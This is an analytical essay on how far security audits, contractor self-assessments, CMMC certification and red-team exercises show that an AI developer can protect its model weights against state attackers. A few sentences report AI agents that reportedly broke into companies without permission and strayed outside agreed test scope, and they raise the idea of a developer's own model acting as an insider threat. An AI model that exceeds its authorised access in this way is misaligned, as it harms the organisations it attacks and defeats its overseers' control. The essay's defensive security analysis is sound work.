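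The contractors' explanations are more informative than the counts. A system administrator at one company knew that its contract required multifactor authentication but thought the cost was a hardship for small businesses and that they did not normally use it. Officials at another believed that strong physical security at their building made it unnecessary. A third company had not set up its network to support multifactor authentication, and did so while the auditors were there. None of these explanations implies that anyone lied. The first two companies had substituted their own judgment for the requirement, and a self-assessment gives nobody else a chance to object.

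The department's contracting offices had no process for verifying a company's security before or after awarding a contract, and did not always know which contracts involved controlled information. In the single incident at the tenth company, classified material reached a commercial cloud and a webmail server and stayed there unprotected for almost two years.

In a 2022 report on research contractors, DoD OIG again found unprotected removable media, as well as gaps in physical security and incident response plans. It asked for more assessments of existing contractors. The head of the procurement office refused because of the administrative and financial burden. The inspector general replied that contracting officers already had the authority to order such assessments. By the end of 2023, DoD OIG had issued five audit reports on contractors' inconsistent compliance.

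### How far the filed scores can be trusted

The best test would compare each contractor's filed score with an assessor's score for the same systems on the same date. The 2019 audit does not allow this comparison because contractors did not yet file scores. Most of the remaining evidence comes from surveys, some paid for by companies that sell help with compliance.

In 2023 a survey for one such company, CyberSheath, found an average score of −15. A company with that score has lost 125 of the 313 available points, or 40 per cent of the standard by weight. Only 36 per cent of respondents had filed a score. Many contractors were evidently willing to report that they fell far short, which complicates the idea that they simply flatter themselves. Yet 81 per cent of respondents said they were compliant on the basis of a self-assessment alone. Some of them must have used "compliant" loosely, perhaps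 to mean that they had a plan.

Scores have since gone up, but contractors doubt them, according to Infosecurity Magazine's August 2026 article *US Defense Contractors Admit Their Rising CMMC Scores May Not Be Accurate*. Figures that MeriTalk reported the same month are probably the nearest thing to a direct measurement of how accurately contractors judge their own security. Of the surveyed contractors that had been through an outside assessment, 63 per cent said they had passed at the first attempt, although 97 per cent had used an outside firm to prepare. A company has little reason to pay for an assessment it expects to fail, so if the answers are accurate, more than a third of these companies had misjudged their readiness even with professional help.

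That share could be too low or too high for contractors in general. Companies assessed before the requirement took effect were probably better prepared than the rest, and some may have preferred not to admit a failure. But a company can fail over a single requirement, so a failed assessment does not mean its security was poor throughout.

### The three levels of certification

The department established the Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification (CMMC) in 2020 to address these problems, and simplified it in 2024. At its first two levels, CMMC added no security requirements but changed who had to confirm that a company met the existing ones. GAO's *Defense Contractor Cybersecurity* (2026), a report by Congress's audit office, describes the three levels.

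| Level | Information the contractor handles | Requirements | Who assesses |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Ordinary non-public contract information | 15 basic ones | The contractor, every year |
| 2 | CUI | All 110 in SP 800-171 | The contractor or, for defence-related information, an outside firm, every three years |
| 3 | Critical CUI | The 110 plus 24 more | DIBCAC, every three years |

At every level, the company must also affirm each year that it still meets the requirements. Outside assessments take place every three years, so the department relies on the company's own affirmation in the two years between them.

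An outside assessor at Level 2 reads documents, interviews staff and tests controls, much as an ISO 27001 auditor does, but the company cannot leave out a requirement by accepting the risk. A company that scores at least 88 can get a conditional certificate if every gap is worth only one point, with narrow exceptions. It must then close all the gaps within 180 days. Multifactor authentication is worth too many points to postpone, so the company that relied on its locked building would have failed even if it had scored 105.

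The 24 extra requirements at Level 3 come from a companion standard, SP 800-172, which NIST wrote to defend against "advanced persistent threats". These are skilled, well-funded attackers, often working for states, who stay in a network for a long time. A Level 3 company must, for example, run a security operations centre around the clock, search its own systems for undetected intruders, and commission regular penetration tests. Only the department's own assessment centre, DIBCAC, may assess companies at this level, according to DCMA, the contract management agency to which it belongs.

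DIBCAC also assesses firms that want to certify contractors. Each firm must first pass a Level 2 assessment of its own systems, which is sensible because its files would show a spy where each client is weak. DoD OIG's *Audit of the DoD’s Process for Authorizing Third Party Organizations* (2025) found that the department had not effectively implemented the 12-step process for authorising these firms. The auditors looked at 11 of the 48 firms authorised by September 2023, and ExecutiveGov reports that two of the 11 had received authorisation without a signed agreement and code of conduct. The code covers objectivity and confidentiality, which contractors and the department most need from an assessor, though a missing signature does not make an assessor incompetent.

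### Lawsuits over false scores

A contractor that files a false score risks a suit under the False Claims Act, a law against defrauding the federal government. The government can recover up to three times its loss, plus penalties. Any private person with evidence can bring the case on the government's behalf and keep 15 to 30 per cent of the proceeds. This person is often an employee who worked on the company's security and whose warnings managers ignored.

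This addresses part of the detection problem in the SolarWinds case, because an engineer who helped calculate a score of 40 knows that the 110 her employer filed is wrong. If the company settles for $2 million, she could receive $300,000 or more. The law applies even when no hacker has stolen anything, because the false claim for payment is itself the offence.

The Act also covers more than deliberate lies. A company acts "knowingly" if it recklessly disregards the truth, so an executive who reports a score of 110 without asking anyone to check it cannot safely rely on having believed the score. A company that was honest and careful but mistaken is still not liable, as under California's SB 53.

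Several contractors have settled cybersecurity cases under the Act, and DoD OIG supported five investigations between 2022 and late 2023. That is a small number among tens of thousands of contractors, and it is weak evidence of how many scores are false. A case requires an insider who knows the facts and is willing to risk their career. At a small company with one part-time administrator, that insider may be the person who filed the score.

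### Why the department stopped

The department planned to introduce CMMC over three years. Phase 1, which began on 10 November 2025, relied on self-assessments. Phase 2 would have required outside assessments at Level 2 a year later. Government assessments at Level 3 were to follow in November 2027. On 13 July 2026 the department suspended Phase 2 (DefenseScoop, *DOD halts cybersecurity requirements for CMMC Phase 2*) and gave a task force 60 days to review the whole programme. The law firm Troutman Pepper Locke (2026) told clients to expect the department to remove requirements for outside or government certification from contracts that already contained them.

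The department gave cost and a shortage of assessors as its reasons. Its chief information officer, Kirsten Davies, said that the later phases could cost small and medium-sized businesses more than $7 billion a year, and that more than 100,000 companies needed an assessment but there were only about 100 approved assessors. The procurement chief, Michael Duffey, said in the department's announcement that the pause would stop the rules from forcing companies out of the industry (Lopez, 2026, *War Department Changes Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification Requirements*).

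There were too few assessors. GAO counted 92 authorised firms and 633 certified assessors in December 2025. If a team of three could complete one assessment a week, those assessors would manage about 10,000 a year. A first round of 100,000 would then take a decade, although each certificate lasts only three years. Companies would have needed certificates only when they bid for new contracts, so not all 100,000 were due in November, but the shortfall would still have come soon. The department could have foreseen it. GAO had found in March that officials had no documented plan for a shortage of assessors, because they considered it outside their control and expected to issue waivers.

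The figure of $7 billion a year deserves more scepticism. Spread over 100,000 companies, it is $70,000 each per year, or $210,000 over the three years that a certificate lasts. The department's earlier estimates put an assessment at between $4,042 and $117,768, depending on the type. Much of the $7 billion must therefore be for something other than the assessor's visit. Some of it is for paperwork. DefenseScoop notes that the main difficulty is often changing internal processes to prove compliance. But some is presumably the price of controls that companies have been required to have since 2017 and never installed. Outside assessment would have made companies pay that part of the cost, but the earlier requirement created it.

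A small firm may still be right that it cannot afford the controls, and the department then has to choose between a less secure supplier and none. Small businesses make up about three-quarters of the industry, and GAO also warned that some might leave it. These concerns are a stronger reason to change the standard for small firms or pay for their security than to keep the standard and stop checking whether they meet it.

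Davies replied that the department was "not reducing cybersecurity", since the 110 requirements still apply and government teams will keep assessing selected companies. Self-assessment is also stricter than it was in 2019, because a company now files a score and affirms it every year. FutureFeed's *DOW CMMC RFI Response Builder*, a compliance vendor's guide to the review, points out that the False Claims Act still applies during the pause. Yet the nine contractors in the 2019 audit had a binding requirement too, and most did not meet important parts of it.

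DefenseScoop reports that the programme's slow start had led some suppliers to put off preparing. Another pause rewards them for waiting, while the companies that bought certificates early have lost the advantage they expected over competitors. Assessment firms will also hesitate to train staff for work that the department may cancel, so the shortage of assessors could be worse when the checks resume.

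Respondents to the review were divided, partly according to their interests. By September the department had received more than 1,100 responses, and according to SC Media's *Pentagon weighs CMMC reforms after industry feedback* (2026) over half supported the pause. That support came mainly from contractors the assessors would have examined. The Cyber AB, which accredits the assessment firms, defended the use of private assessors as the opposite of bureaucracy, but accepted that the programme should cut duplicate paperwork and inconsistent interpretations. Arrington (2026), a former chief information officer of the department, argued in *CMMC Works. Now let’s sharpen it* that this was the wrong moment to loosen the standard.

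The department has not committed to bringing back outside assessment. Davies and Duffey did not rule out cancelling CMMC. *DoD Suspends CMMC Deadlines and Seeks to Reassess Requirements*, an alert from the law firm Greenberg Traurig, lists "alternatives to third-party compliance structures" among the subjects for the task force. The department also asked companies how it could make better use of self-attestation, according to the SBA Office of Advocacy, which represents small businesses within the government. In late October, Federal News Network's *RFI offers path forward for DoD with CMMC* (2026) reported that the task force had outlined several short- and medium-term steps to deal with the programme's long-standing problems.

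### Which lessons apply to AI developers

The objections that stopped Phase 2 are much weaker for frontier developers, because only a handful of companies would need assessors, rather than 100,000, and they are not small businesses. The most expensive assessment in the department's estimates would cost about 0.15 per cent of the $78 million that RAND cited for training GPT-4, and one ten times as expensive would still cost under 2 per cent. The main shortage would be of people who understand both AI computing clusters and state-level attackers. The department kept Level 3 for its own assessors, which suggests that it did not expect to find enough comparable skill, or perhaps enough trustworthiness, in the private market.

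AI developers are likely to make similar errors when they assess their own security. A large developer has a better security team than a small parts manufacturer, but its engineers can also persuade themselves that one safeguard makes another unnecessary, and they are under pressure to release a product. The frontier AI frameworks also have no shared list, like the 110 requirements for defence contractors, that would help an outsider notice the missing safeguard.

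The threat of refusing a contract gives the department less leverage over a frontier AI developer than over a parts supplier with no other customer. A developer with millions of commercial users can more easily give up the contract, and an agency that depends on its model may be reluctant to insist, as agencies were with Microsoft's GCC High. The False Claims Act is also limited, because it covers only claims for government money. An engineer who knew that her employer had lied to the public about protecting its model weights could use the Act only if the lie had also helped the company get paid by the government.

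As with FedRAMP, even a pass at Level 3 would cover only the protection of the government's information. A developer's weights would be covered only if they were CUI or were on the same systems as CUI, and a company can reduce the cost of certification by keeping CUI on a small, separate network.

A version for AI developers would also need faster updates and more frequent assessments. Contractors must still meet the 2020 version of SP 800-171, although NIST replaced it in May 2024, and officials told GAO that updating the assessors' training and exams after a rule change could take up to a year. Contractors' assessments are three years apart, and in that time an AI developer could train, release and retire several generations of models.

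## Penetration tests and red-team exercises

The audits described so far mostly check whether safeguards are in place, whereas security testers try to get past them. In a penetration test, testers try to break into an agreed set of systems and report the weaknesses they find. In a red-team exercise, they simulate an attack on a whole organisation, usually without warning its security staff, to learn whether it detects the attack and how it responds.

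AI companies also use the term "red-teaming" for a different activity, in which testers try to get a model to produce harmful answers, such as instructions for making a weapon. These tests don't measure network security, because a model could refuse every harmful request while a thief was copying its weights. The two activities overlap if a developer lets an AI agent work inside its network, because someone who tricks the agent may gain whatever access it has. Below, "red team" means a group that attacks an organisation, not a model.

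### How each test runs

Suppose Larkfield, the hypothetical developer with the SOC 2 report, buys a penetration test of its customer API. Larkfield and the testers agree on the rules of engagement: which machines the testers may attack and when, what they must not do, and whom to call if something breaks. Larkfield's engineers usually know about the test and may give the testers accounts to save time. The testers then spend perhaps two weeks looking for as many weaknesses as they can. Their report ranks the weaknesses by severity and explains how to fix them, and the testers may return to check the fixes.

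A red-team exercise starts from an objective. Larkfield might place a harmless marker file beside the weights of its unreleased model and ask the red team to retrieve it. The team can start with a website, an employee's inbox or a supplier's account. It needs only one route to the file, so it ignores flaws that don't help it get there. A few senior managers know about the exercise, but the security staff do not, since they would watch more closely if they did. The work takes months, partly because the team moves slowly to avoid attention. The team's report describes the attack step by step, so Larkfield can compare each step with what its defenders saw and did.

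The penetration test gives Larkfield a better list of flaws in the API. But the European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2025/1190* (2025), which sets testing rules for financial firms, notes that such tests often examine one system in isolation and miss the full course of a targeted attack on people, processes and technology. Larkfield's penetration testers would not look at the researchers' shared storage, because it is outside the scope of their test. A red team hunting for the weights might well find the copy there.

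### The financial regulators' schemes

Financial regulators run some of the most developed red-team schemes. The Bank of England and other UK regulators have used one called CBEST since 2014. The European Central Bank publishes a similar framework, TIBER-EU, which national authorities may choose to adopt. The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA) has since made such tests compulsory for many large financial firms, and a 2025 Commission regulation made TIBER-EU's methods binding.

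All of them are "intelligence-led". An outside threat intelligence company first studies who is likely to attack the firm and what those attackers could find out about it. Testers then imitate those attackers on the firm's live systems. The table draws on the Bank of England's *CBEST Threat Intelligence-Led Assessments*, the ECB's *TIBER-EU Framework* (2025), the Commission's regulation and a summary of DORA by the legal blog Regulation Tomorrow (2025).

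| | CBEST | DORA tests |
|---|---|---|
| Firms covered | Those the regulator selects, volunteers, and some firms that have had an incident | The largest banks, exchanges, insurers and payment companies, unless the authority exempts them |
| Frequency | No fixed interval | At least every three years |
| Active testing | About 14 weeks, or longer if the scope requires it | At least 12 weeks |
| Who proposes the scenarios | The threat intelligence company | The threat intelligence company |
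| Who settles them | The firm and its contractors, after the regulator's comments | A manager at the firm picks at least three, and the authority approves the report containing them |
| Who vets the testers | The Bank of England accredits companies, and CREST, an industry body, certifies individuals | The firm, under the Commission's rules, and the authority can object |

A firm has less control over the scope of a CBEST test than Larkfield had over the scope of its SOC 2 report. The regulator names the business services that matter, and the firm proposes the systems behind them. The regulator and the firm then agree on what the testers should try to compromise. Under the EU rules, the firm selects the services, but the authority must approve its choice.

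The EU requires an outside red team to have a manager with at least five years' experience, at least two more testers with two years each, and five references from earlier work. A firm can hire testers who don't meet these requirements only in exceptional circumstances, and it must then take steps to reduce the added risk. Some firms are allowed to use their own staff for two tests in a row before they must hire outsiders. The ECB notes that significant banks cannot use internal testers at all.

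During a test, a small "control team" inside the firm manages the risks and can stop the attack. If the testers get stuck, the control team can give them a "leg-up", which is information or access that lets them try the next step. Afterwards the defenders write their own account, replay the attack with the testers and discuss what each side missed. The firm then sends the authority a summary and a repair plan.

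The authority then issues an attestation, which here means a statement that the test followed the rules. The ECB stresses that nobody passes or fails. A bank whose defenders missed every attack could receive the same attestation as one whose defenders caught them all, so a customer who saw only the attestation would learn little about how well the bank resists attacks. The findings stay confidential. Under CBEST, a firm removes technical details such as system names even before it sends its reports to the regulator.

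The Bank of England also requires testers to tell the regulator if they suspect that a firm has left out vulnerable systems, warned its security staff, altered the final reports or pressed for a favourable result. Firms must report testers who try to manipulate the process.

### What CBEST finds

The Bank of England's *2025 CBEST Thematic* (2025) covers 13 assessments in which testers used 469 successful tactics, an average of 36 per firm. A high count does not necessarily mean weak security, because one attack can involve many small steps. The Bank did not report how many firms stopped the testers before they could have done serious damage.

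Testers exploited unpatched or badly configured systems, weak passwords, passwords staff had saved in spreadsheets, and accounts with more access than they needed. Some firms had not separated their critical systems from the rest of the network, and some helpdesks did not properly check who was calling. Many firms' monitoring was too poorly tuned to detect an attack early.

Most of these are ordinary faults, even though the scenarios commonly featured highly capable state attackers and organised criminals. An auditor working from a list like the defence department's 110 requirements would also look for many of them. A red team adds evidence about which faults an attacker can combine to reach something valuable.

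The firms also scored their own threat intelligence work, and the scores exceeded their targets in every area. These scores measure how well a firm studies its attackers, so they do not contradict the test results. Together, the scores and test results suggest that a firm can rate itself highly at understanding attacks and still be poor at stopping them.

### Two exercises by CISA

CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, publishes detailed accounts of some of its red-team exercises without naming the organisations tested. The best known began in early 2023, when a CISA team attacked a large federal civilian agency without notice, imitating a state-level attacker. CISA published the results in July 2024.

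The exercise lasted about eight months. After five months, CISA told the agency's security operations centre, the team that watches for intruders, about the exercise. CISA saw no sign that the centre had been actively investigating. By then the red team controlled both main parts of the agency's network, had reached its most sensitive servers and had crossed into another organisation's network. After meeting its first objectives, the red team had also started to imitate less skilled attackers in the hope of being noticed.

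The agency's security software caught several of the red team's programs, but staff did not always review the alerts. System administrators spent weeks looking into odd activity, but the security centre never heard about it. An auditor who checked only whether the agency had security software and a monitoring team would have missed these failures.

CISA listed 16 findings about the agency it tested. The agency had not divided its network well enough to contain an intruder, and most of its machines could send data to a wide range of outside addresses. Nobody had changed the passwords of two powerful accounts for more than eight years. The most sensitive servers had no noticeable extra protection. The agency kept some logs for only 60 to 90 days, so the record of the original break-in could have been gone after five months.

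The agency's monitoring did not flag 8 gigabytes of continuous traffic that a faulty red-team tool generated in a single afternoon. This lapse is especially relevant to model weights, because a thief who removed 8 gigabytes a day would have a terabyte in about four months, which is less time than the red team went unnoticed.

The agency's defenders were used to catching their internal red team, whose habits they knew. A team with different habits avoided nearly all of the defenders' detection rules. This supports the Bank of England's advice that firms change testers between assessments.

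CISA also observed that ordinary audits and assessments rarely examine routes between organisations, because of obstacles such as network ownership and legal agreements. Frontier developers that keep weights with cloud providers and partner companies have many such routes.

CISA's *Enhancing Cyber Resilience* describes a more mixed result from an exercise of about three months, which a critical infrastructure organisation had requested. The red team's deceptive emails failed because of a previously undiscovered technical control. The team then got in through a back door apparently left behind by an earlier outside security assessment. A real attacker could use such a back door in the same way, which is a reason for the EU rule that testers remove these tools when they finish.

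CISA promptly reported the weakness that had let its red team in, and the organisation's defenders began hunting for intruders. Over several weeks they removed the red team from all but four machines. The team still reached some sensitive business systems but did not find a way into the networks that control industrial equipment. The two sides eventually agreed that the defenders would only watch, so that the exercise could continue. As a result, nobody knows whether the defenders would have expelled the team.

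As with Microsoft's old signing key, the organisation already knew about one of the problems. Its security staff had reported the vulnerability, but its leaders misjudged the risk and gave the repair a low priority. CISA chose to publish both cases for their lessons, so they do not show the failure rate for American organisations.

### What a state can do that a red team cannot

EU rules normally require an outside red team to have at least three people, and the active phase must last at least 12 weeks. Three people working full-time for 12 weeks would put in 36 person-weeks. An operation in RAND's OC4 class, which covers routine operations by leading cyber powers, has 100 people for a year, or 5,200 person-weeks, about 144 times as much. A real red team may be larger than the minimum, and inside information saves it a lot of work, but neither is likely to make up the difference.

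A state can also wait longer than a red team with a fixed end date. It can get an agent hired at an AI company and wait two years for her to gain access to the weights. An intruder already inside the network can stay inactive for months, until the logs of his entry have been deleted.

TIBER-EU requires contracts to prohibit testers from using blackmail and from threatening or bribing employees. A red team can fool an engineer with a false email, but it cannot offer him $2 million or threaten his parents in another country. The Bank of England acknowledges that real attackers may have months to prepare and face fewer legal and ethical limits. It adds that contractors often find knowledge of a firm's internal networks the hardest thing to gain by acceptable means.

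Testers also need permission to attack suppliers. The ECB recommends that firms write such permission into their technology contracts, but a supplier with thousands of customers may refuse. Real attackers can target suppliers without permission, as the SVR did when it tampered with SolarWinds' Orion software. A state could likewise alter equipment on its way to a data centre. Few red teams could get permission to do the same, and CBEST may leave out physical attacks altogether.

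States can stockpile flaws that software makers do not know about for use against the most valuable targets. A testing company will normally report such a flaw so that the maker can fix it. It therefore has fewer available, and little reason to use one on a client it can break into with an old password.

Companies can partly make up for these limits by giving testers some access at the start. A red team cannot bribe an engineer, but Larkfield can lend it an engineer's account and laptop. The Bank of England suggests using real user profiles and live devices to simulate malicious insiders. If the testers reach the weights in two days, Larkfield knows that a spy who recruited one engineer with the same access could probably do so too, but not how easily a spy could recruit one. Larkfield can simulate an attack through a flaw it doesn't know about in the same way, by giving the testers control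 of one server and watching what happens next.

### How AI changes the tests

Much of the cost of a test is skilled people's time, so AI agents that can do part of the work should make testing cheaper. The reported break-ins by OpenAI and Anthropic agents in the summer of 2026 suggest that some can, since an agent that can break into a company without permission should also be useful for authorised tests.

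The greater benefit may be that a company can test more, and more often. A 12-week exercise every three years covers less than 8 per cent of that time. An AI developer could have agents attack its systems every night, retry old attacks after each change, and check thousands of minor machines that a human team would skip. Such testing is well suited to finding the common faults that the Bank of England and CISA describe, such as old passwords and missing patches. The saving on a full red-team exercise is probably smaller, because people still have to study the likely attackers, agree the scenarios, manage the risks and work with the defenders afterwards.

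Attackers also benefit from AI. The Bank of England lists AI-driven automation among the techniques of highly capable attackers, and Britain's National Cyber Security Centre warns in the same publication that AI has made phishing easier. The Prudential Regulation Authority, which supervises British banks, says it is focusing more on cyber resilience partly because of recent developments in AI and geopolitical tension. A good test result from 2024 is therefore weaker evidence that a company could withstand the attackers of late 2026, even if its systems have not changed.

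TIBER-EU contracts prohibit testers from attacking systems outside the agreed scope, but the summer's incidents show that an AI agent may not stay within such limits. The EU's requirements for years of experience and references were written for people and give a bank little help in judging whether an agent is safe to use. A frontier developer that tests its network with its own model has a further problem, because the model may be one of the insiders that the developer's security is supposed to contain.

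### Tests of frontier developers' own networks

Frontier developers have disclosed little about red-team exercises against their own networks, although several have promised frequent ones under the EU code. Anthropic, for example, claimed that its weights were "highly protected" without giving the basic facts that CISA published about the federal agency: how long the red team had, how far it got and when the defenders noticed. Without such facts, "conducts regular red-teaming" could mean a week of work by three colleagues or five months of work by an outside team.

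AI developers have a better reason than most organisations to keep test results secret. CISA could keep an agency anonymous because there are many agencies, and the Bank of England could combine the results of 13 firms. There are so few frontier developers that readers, including foreign intelligence services, might guess which one an anonymous report described. That risk is a good reason to withhold technical details and to delay publication until the company has fixed the faults, but a weaker reason to withhold how long the exercise lasted or whether the testers were outsiders.

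Some security tests of AI developers result from rules that apply to their customers. FedRAMP's penetration test is one, but it covers only systems inside the approved boundary. Under DORA, when financial firms that share a technology supplier pool their red-team tests, at least one scenario must include the supplier's systems that support the firms' critical functions. If European banks ran such functions on a developer's model, a red team supervised by a regulator could test part of the developer's network. The test would focus on the banks' services, however, and would probably exclude an unreleased model on a separate training cluster.

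## Why a passed audit does not show resistance to skilled attackers

A passed security audit shows that certain safeguards existed and worked during a certain period, but it is weak evidence that an AI developer could stop a foreign intelligence service from stealing its model weights. Auditors test a list of controls against criteria meant for ordinary businesses, often using a sample of records, and the company usually proposes the scope. A skilled attacker can try methods that are not on the list and needs only one that works. Some of these limits apply to any audit, while others apply only to the schemes that companies now use.

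### Lists, boundaries and routes

Any list of controls is based on assumptions about how attacks happen. Herley (2016), in *Unfalsifiability of security claims*, points out that an auditor can observe whether a system meets a set of security goals, but no observation can show that it will never suffer a theft, because the theft may not have happened yet. A system can meet every goal and still fail when an attacker "steps outside" the defenders' model by using a method they had not considered.

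Even a system backed by far stronger evidence than an audit can turn out to be vulnerable. *SoK* (2024), a paper on guarantees in software security, describes how researchers proved mathematically that seL4, the core of an operating system, let information flow through its storage only where its security policy allowed. Five years later, the discovery of Spectre, a processor flaw, broke the guarantee because the proof had assumed that the hardware was sound. An auditor who reads policies and samples logs makes many more assumptions and records few of them.

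A pass also applies only to the systems inside the audit's boundary. RAND lists five settings in which a developer must protect its weights: training, research, internal use, the public API, and sites where another organisation runs the model. The SOC 2 report for Larkfield, the hypothetical developer, covered only the API. Government audits can have the same problem. Mitch and colleagues report that in 2024 a US government watchdog found federal health-data audits too narrow to assess how well organisations protected electronic records.

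Weak criteria are a problem with current schemes more than with auditing itself. SOC 2 and ISO 27001 let a company decide which attackers to plan for, and an ordinary business has good reason to plan for criminals. But the draft standard by Thiergart and colleagues is designed to defend against the strongest state attackers, and it draws on FedRAMP's baselines and the US intelligence agencies' rules for secure rooms. An auditor could test a developer against a standard like this, and a pass would then be stronger evidence of resistance to skilled attackers, though an attacker could still use a method the standard had missed.

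A passed audit does not show resistance to skilled attackers mainly because they can choose their route. RAND warns that extra spending against one category of attack does not make up for a gap in another, so a company with excellent software defences can still lose its model weights to an attacker who bribes an engineer. If a building has ten unlocked doors and an audit gets nine of them locked, a burglar who tries one door at random now gets in only one time in ten, but a burglar who tries every door still gets in.

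To steal a model's weights, an attacker needs a complete route, which is harder to find than a single flaw. He may have to get through a laptop, an account, a storage system and a monitored network in turn, and the defenders can stop him if they notice him at any point before he gets the weights out.

### What 25 clean records show

Suppose Larkfield requires two people to approve every access to its weights, and staff accessed them 2,000 times in six months. An auditor picks 25 of those accesses at random and finds two approvals for each.

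If the true share of faulty accesses is p, the chance that all 25 look clean is (1 − p)^25. With a fault rate of 5 per cent, that chance is about 28 per cent, so a clean sample would be unremarkable. The usual 95 per cent limit is the fault rate at which a clean sample would turn up only one time in 20:

(1 − p)^25 = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/25) ≈ 0.11

The sample is therefore compatible with a fault rate of about 11 per cent, or roughly 225 accesses without proper approval. A statistical shortcut called the "rule of three" divides three by the sample size, which here gives 12 per cent. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, a note for surgeons, takes the rule from a 1983 paper titled "If nothing goes wrong is everything alright?"

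Eleven per cent is an upper limit on the fault rate, not an estimate of it. The auditor usually has evidence beyond the sample. If she has also watched the software block access to the files when a second approval was missing, she should expect a fault rate far below 11 per cent. Winkler, Smith and Fryback (2002), in *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems*, argue for using all such knowledge openly. They warn that a deliberately cautious limit can lead to a bad decision if someone later relies on it.

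The calculation assumes that the list of accesses is complete, that the auditor chose from it at random and that she would recognise a fault if she saw one. The last assumption does not always hold, because auditors' tools sometimes miss faults. Mitch and colleagues describe tests of the scanners that check companies against the payment-card industry's standard. Some scanners did not reliably detect known flaws, and companies with serious weaknesses sometimes received certificates.

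The 11 per cent limit applies to the rate of routine mistakes, but a thief may need only one improper access. If an auditor samples 25 of 2,000 records, the sample has a 1.25 per cent chance of including that access. The auditor would have to check 1,900 records to have a 95 per cent chance of finding it.

Auditors can easily avoid sampling by having a computer check all 2,000 records for two approvals. That check would still miss a thief who had taken over both approvers' accounts or who reached the weights without using the approval system.

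### What three failed attacks show

Larkfield could instead hire three red teams, one after another, to try to steal the weights. If all three fail, the same formula gives a much higher limit:

(1 − p)^3 = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/3) ≈ 0.63

If three teams try to break in and all fail, an equally able attacker could still have a 63 per cent chance of success. If each team had a 50 per cent chance of getting in, all three would still fail one time in eight.

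With so few attempts, the estimate of an attacker's chance of success depends heavily on what one believed beforehand. Someone who initially considered every success rate equally likely would put the next attacker's chance at 20 per cent after three failed attempts. Another standard "neutral" starting point gives 12.5 per cent. Winkler and colleagues note that such starting points can lead to conflicting recommendations before any failure of the system has been seen, which is one reason they prefer to use real information about the system.

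More failed attempts would lower the limit, but slowly. Larkfield would need 59 failed attacks in a row to bring it down to 5 per cent. Run one after another at 12 weeks each, they would take nearly 14 years, and Larkfield would have rebuilt its network several times by then.

The formula also assumes that every attempt has the same chance of success, that the attempts are independent, and that the next attacker is no better than the testers. Red teams work under similar rules, so their failures are not independent. If the only way in is a bribe, which testers may not offer, a hundred teams would fail for the same reason. For an attacker in RAND's OC4 class, with 100 people and a year, the three failed attempts put no upper limit on the chance of success.

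Counting successes and failures, however, leaves out much of what a red team learns. RAND recommends giving testers the system's design and code, employees' credentials and any other access that lets them test another part of the defences. They should test each independent layer separately, and the company should treat the failure of any layer as a failure of the whole system. If three teams start inside the network with an engineer's account and still can't reach the weights, that is much better evidence of security than three teams failing to get past the email filter. The upper limit on the attackers' success rate is still 63 per cent, but it now applies to attackers who begin with that access.

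### One claim under five kinds of scrutiny

Larkfield announces that "no single employee can copy the weights". This is harder to achieve than it sounds because, as RAND notes, much existing software for debugging models and studying their inner workings gives its user full access to the weights. Even a tool that returns one weight at a time is unsafe, because an employee can run it repeatedly. One design RAND suggests lets researchers run their own code on the weights but take out only 1 gigabyte of results a month. At that rate, one person would need about 83 years to remove a one-terabyte model.

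In a self-attestation, Larkfield's head of security signs the claim, which commits the company to a precise statement. As with the federal software form, the statement can still be an honest mistake, for instance if she and her engineers thought only of the main storage system and forgot a debugging tool.

A SOC 2 Type 2 report could provide more evidence if Larkfield included the approval rule among its controls. The accountant would check that the software requires a second person's approval and that accesses sampled from across the period had two approvals. A clean result would be good evidence that the rule operated on the systems in the report. But Larkfield's actual scope covers only the machines that answer customers, and its claim is about the weights wherever they are.

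ISO 27001 certification would mainly show that Larkfield had a working process for considering theft by insiders. That process might have led Larkfield to adopt the two-person rule, or it might equally have led a manager to accept in writing that four administrators can bypass the rule in an emergency. Larkfield could earn the certificate in either case, but the public claim would be false in the second.

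In a FedRAMP-style assessment, the government would set the access controls, an outside assessor would test them, and a penetration tester would try to get around them. For machines inside the assessment boundary, this would be better evidence than the SOC 2 report, because someone would have tried to bypass the controls as well as checked that they exist. The copy on the training cluster would probably remain outside the boundary.

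A red team could test the claim directly. Larkfield would lend it one engineer's account and ask it to retrieve the weights or a marker file. If the team succeeds, the claim is false, even if the other documents support it. If it fails, Larkfield knows only that these testers could not do it with this account in the time they had. An administrator's account might give a different result, so the team should try the most powerful accounts too. It could identify them from an auditor's inventory of who has which permissions.

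Even if the claim is true, a state may be able to steal the weights, because it doesn't have to rely on a single employee. RAND suggests limiting the monthly quota to about 50 accounts. An intruder who controlled all 50 could take out a terabyte in 20 months, unless Larkfield also capped total output, as RAND recommends.

### The evidence for basic controls

The best objection to this argument is that capable attackers often use ordinary methods, so the ordinary controls that an audit checks may stop them. Britain has tested this idea on a large scale with Cyber Essentials, a government certification scheme that began in 2014. It requires five basic controls: firewalls, secure settings, limits on user access, protection against malicious software and prompt security updates.

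Cyber Essentials grew out of attacks on several large organisations. In *A decade of Cyber Essentials*, Anne W, writing for Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, recalls that investigators judged each attack to be the work of a capable attacker using techniques that were not cutting-edge. One or more of the scheme's five controls would have stopped each attack from progressing. Microsoft's forgotten signing key and the unchanged passwords that CISA's red team found at a federal agency fit the same pattern.

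*Cyber Essentials impact evaluation* (2024), a study for the British science and technology department (DSIT), states that the scheme's controls mitigate 99 per cent of vulnerabilities that attackers can exploit over the internet. The research behind that figure, *Basic Cyber Hygiene* by Such, Ciholas and colleagues, supports a more modest claim. They drew 200 known software flaws at random and found that 137 applied to at least one of four small businesses. They judged that the controls would fully mitigate 69.3 per cent of these and partly mitigate another 29.2 per cent.

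The partly mitigated flaws matter most for defence against states. In 38 of those 40 cases, the business was exposed until the software's maker released a fix, and states collect flaws for which no fix exists. Such and colleagues also assumed that the businesses applied the controls almost perfectly, and excluded insiders and targeted attacks by advanced groups.

Badva, Das Chowdhury and colleagues (2024) found a similar pattern in real incidents. For *Assessing Effectiveness of Cyber Essentials Technical Controls*, they reconstructed 45 breaches from a security company's files, many of them involving phishing or unpatched software. The five Cyber Essentials controls could have stopped most of the attacks at the start, but once an intruder was further inside, the victims also needed safeguards such as logging, monitoring and backups. The researchers already knew how each attack had unfolded,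 so they could more easily see where a control would have worked.

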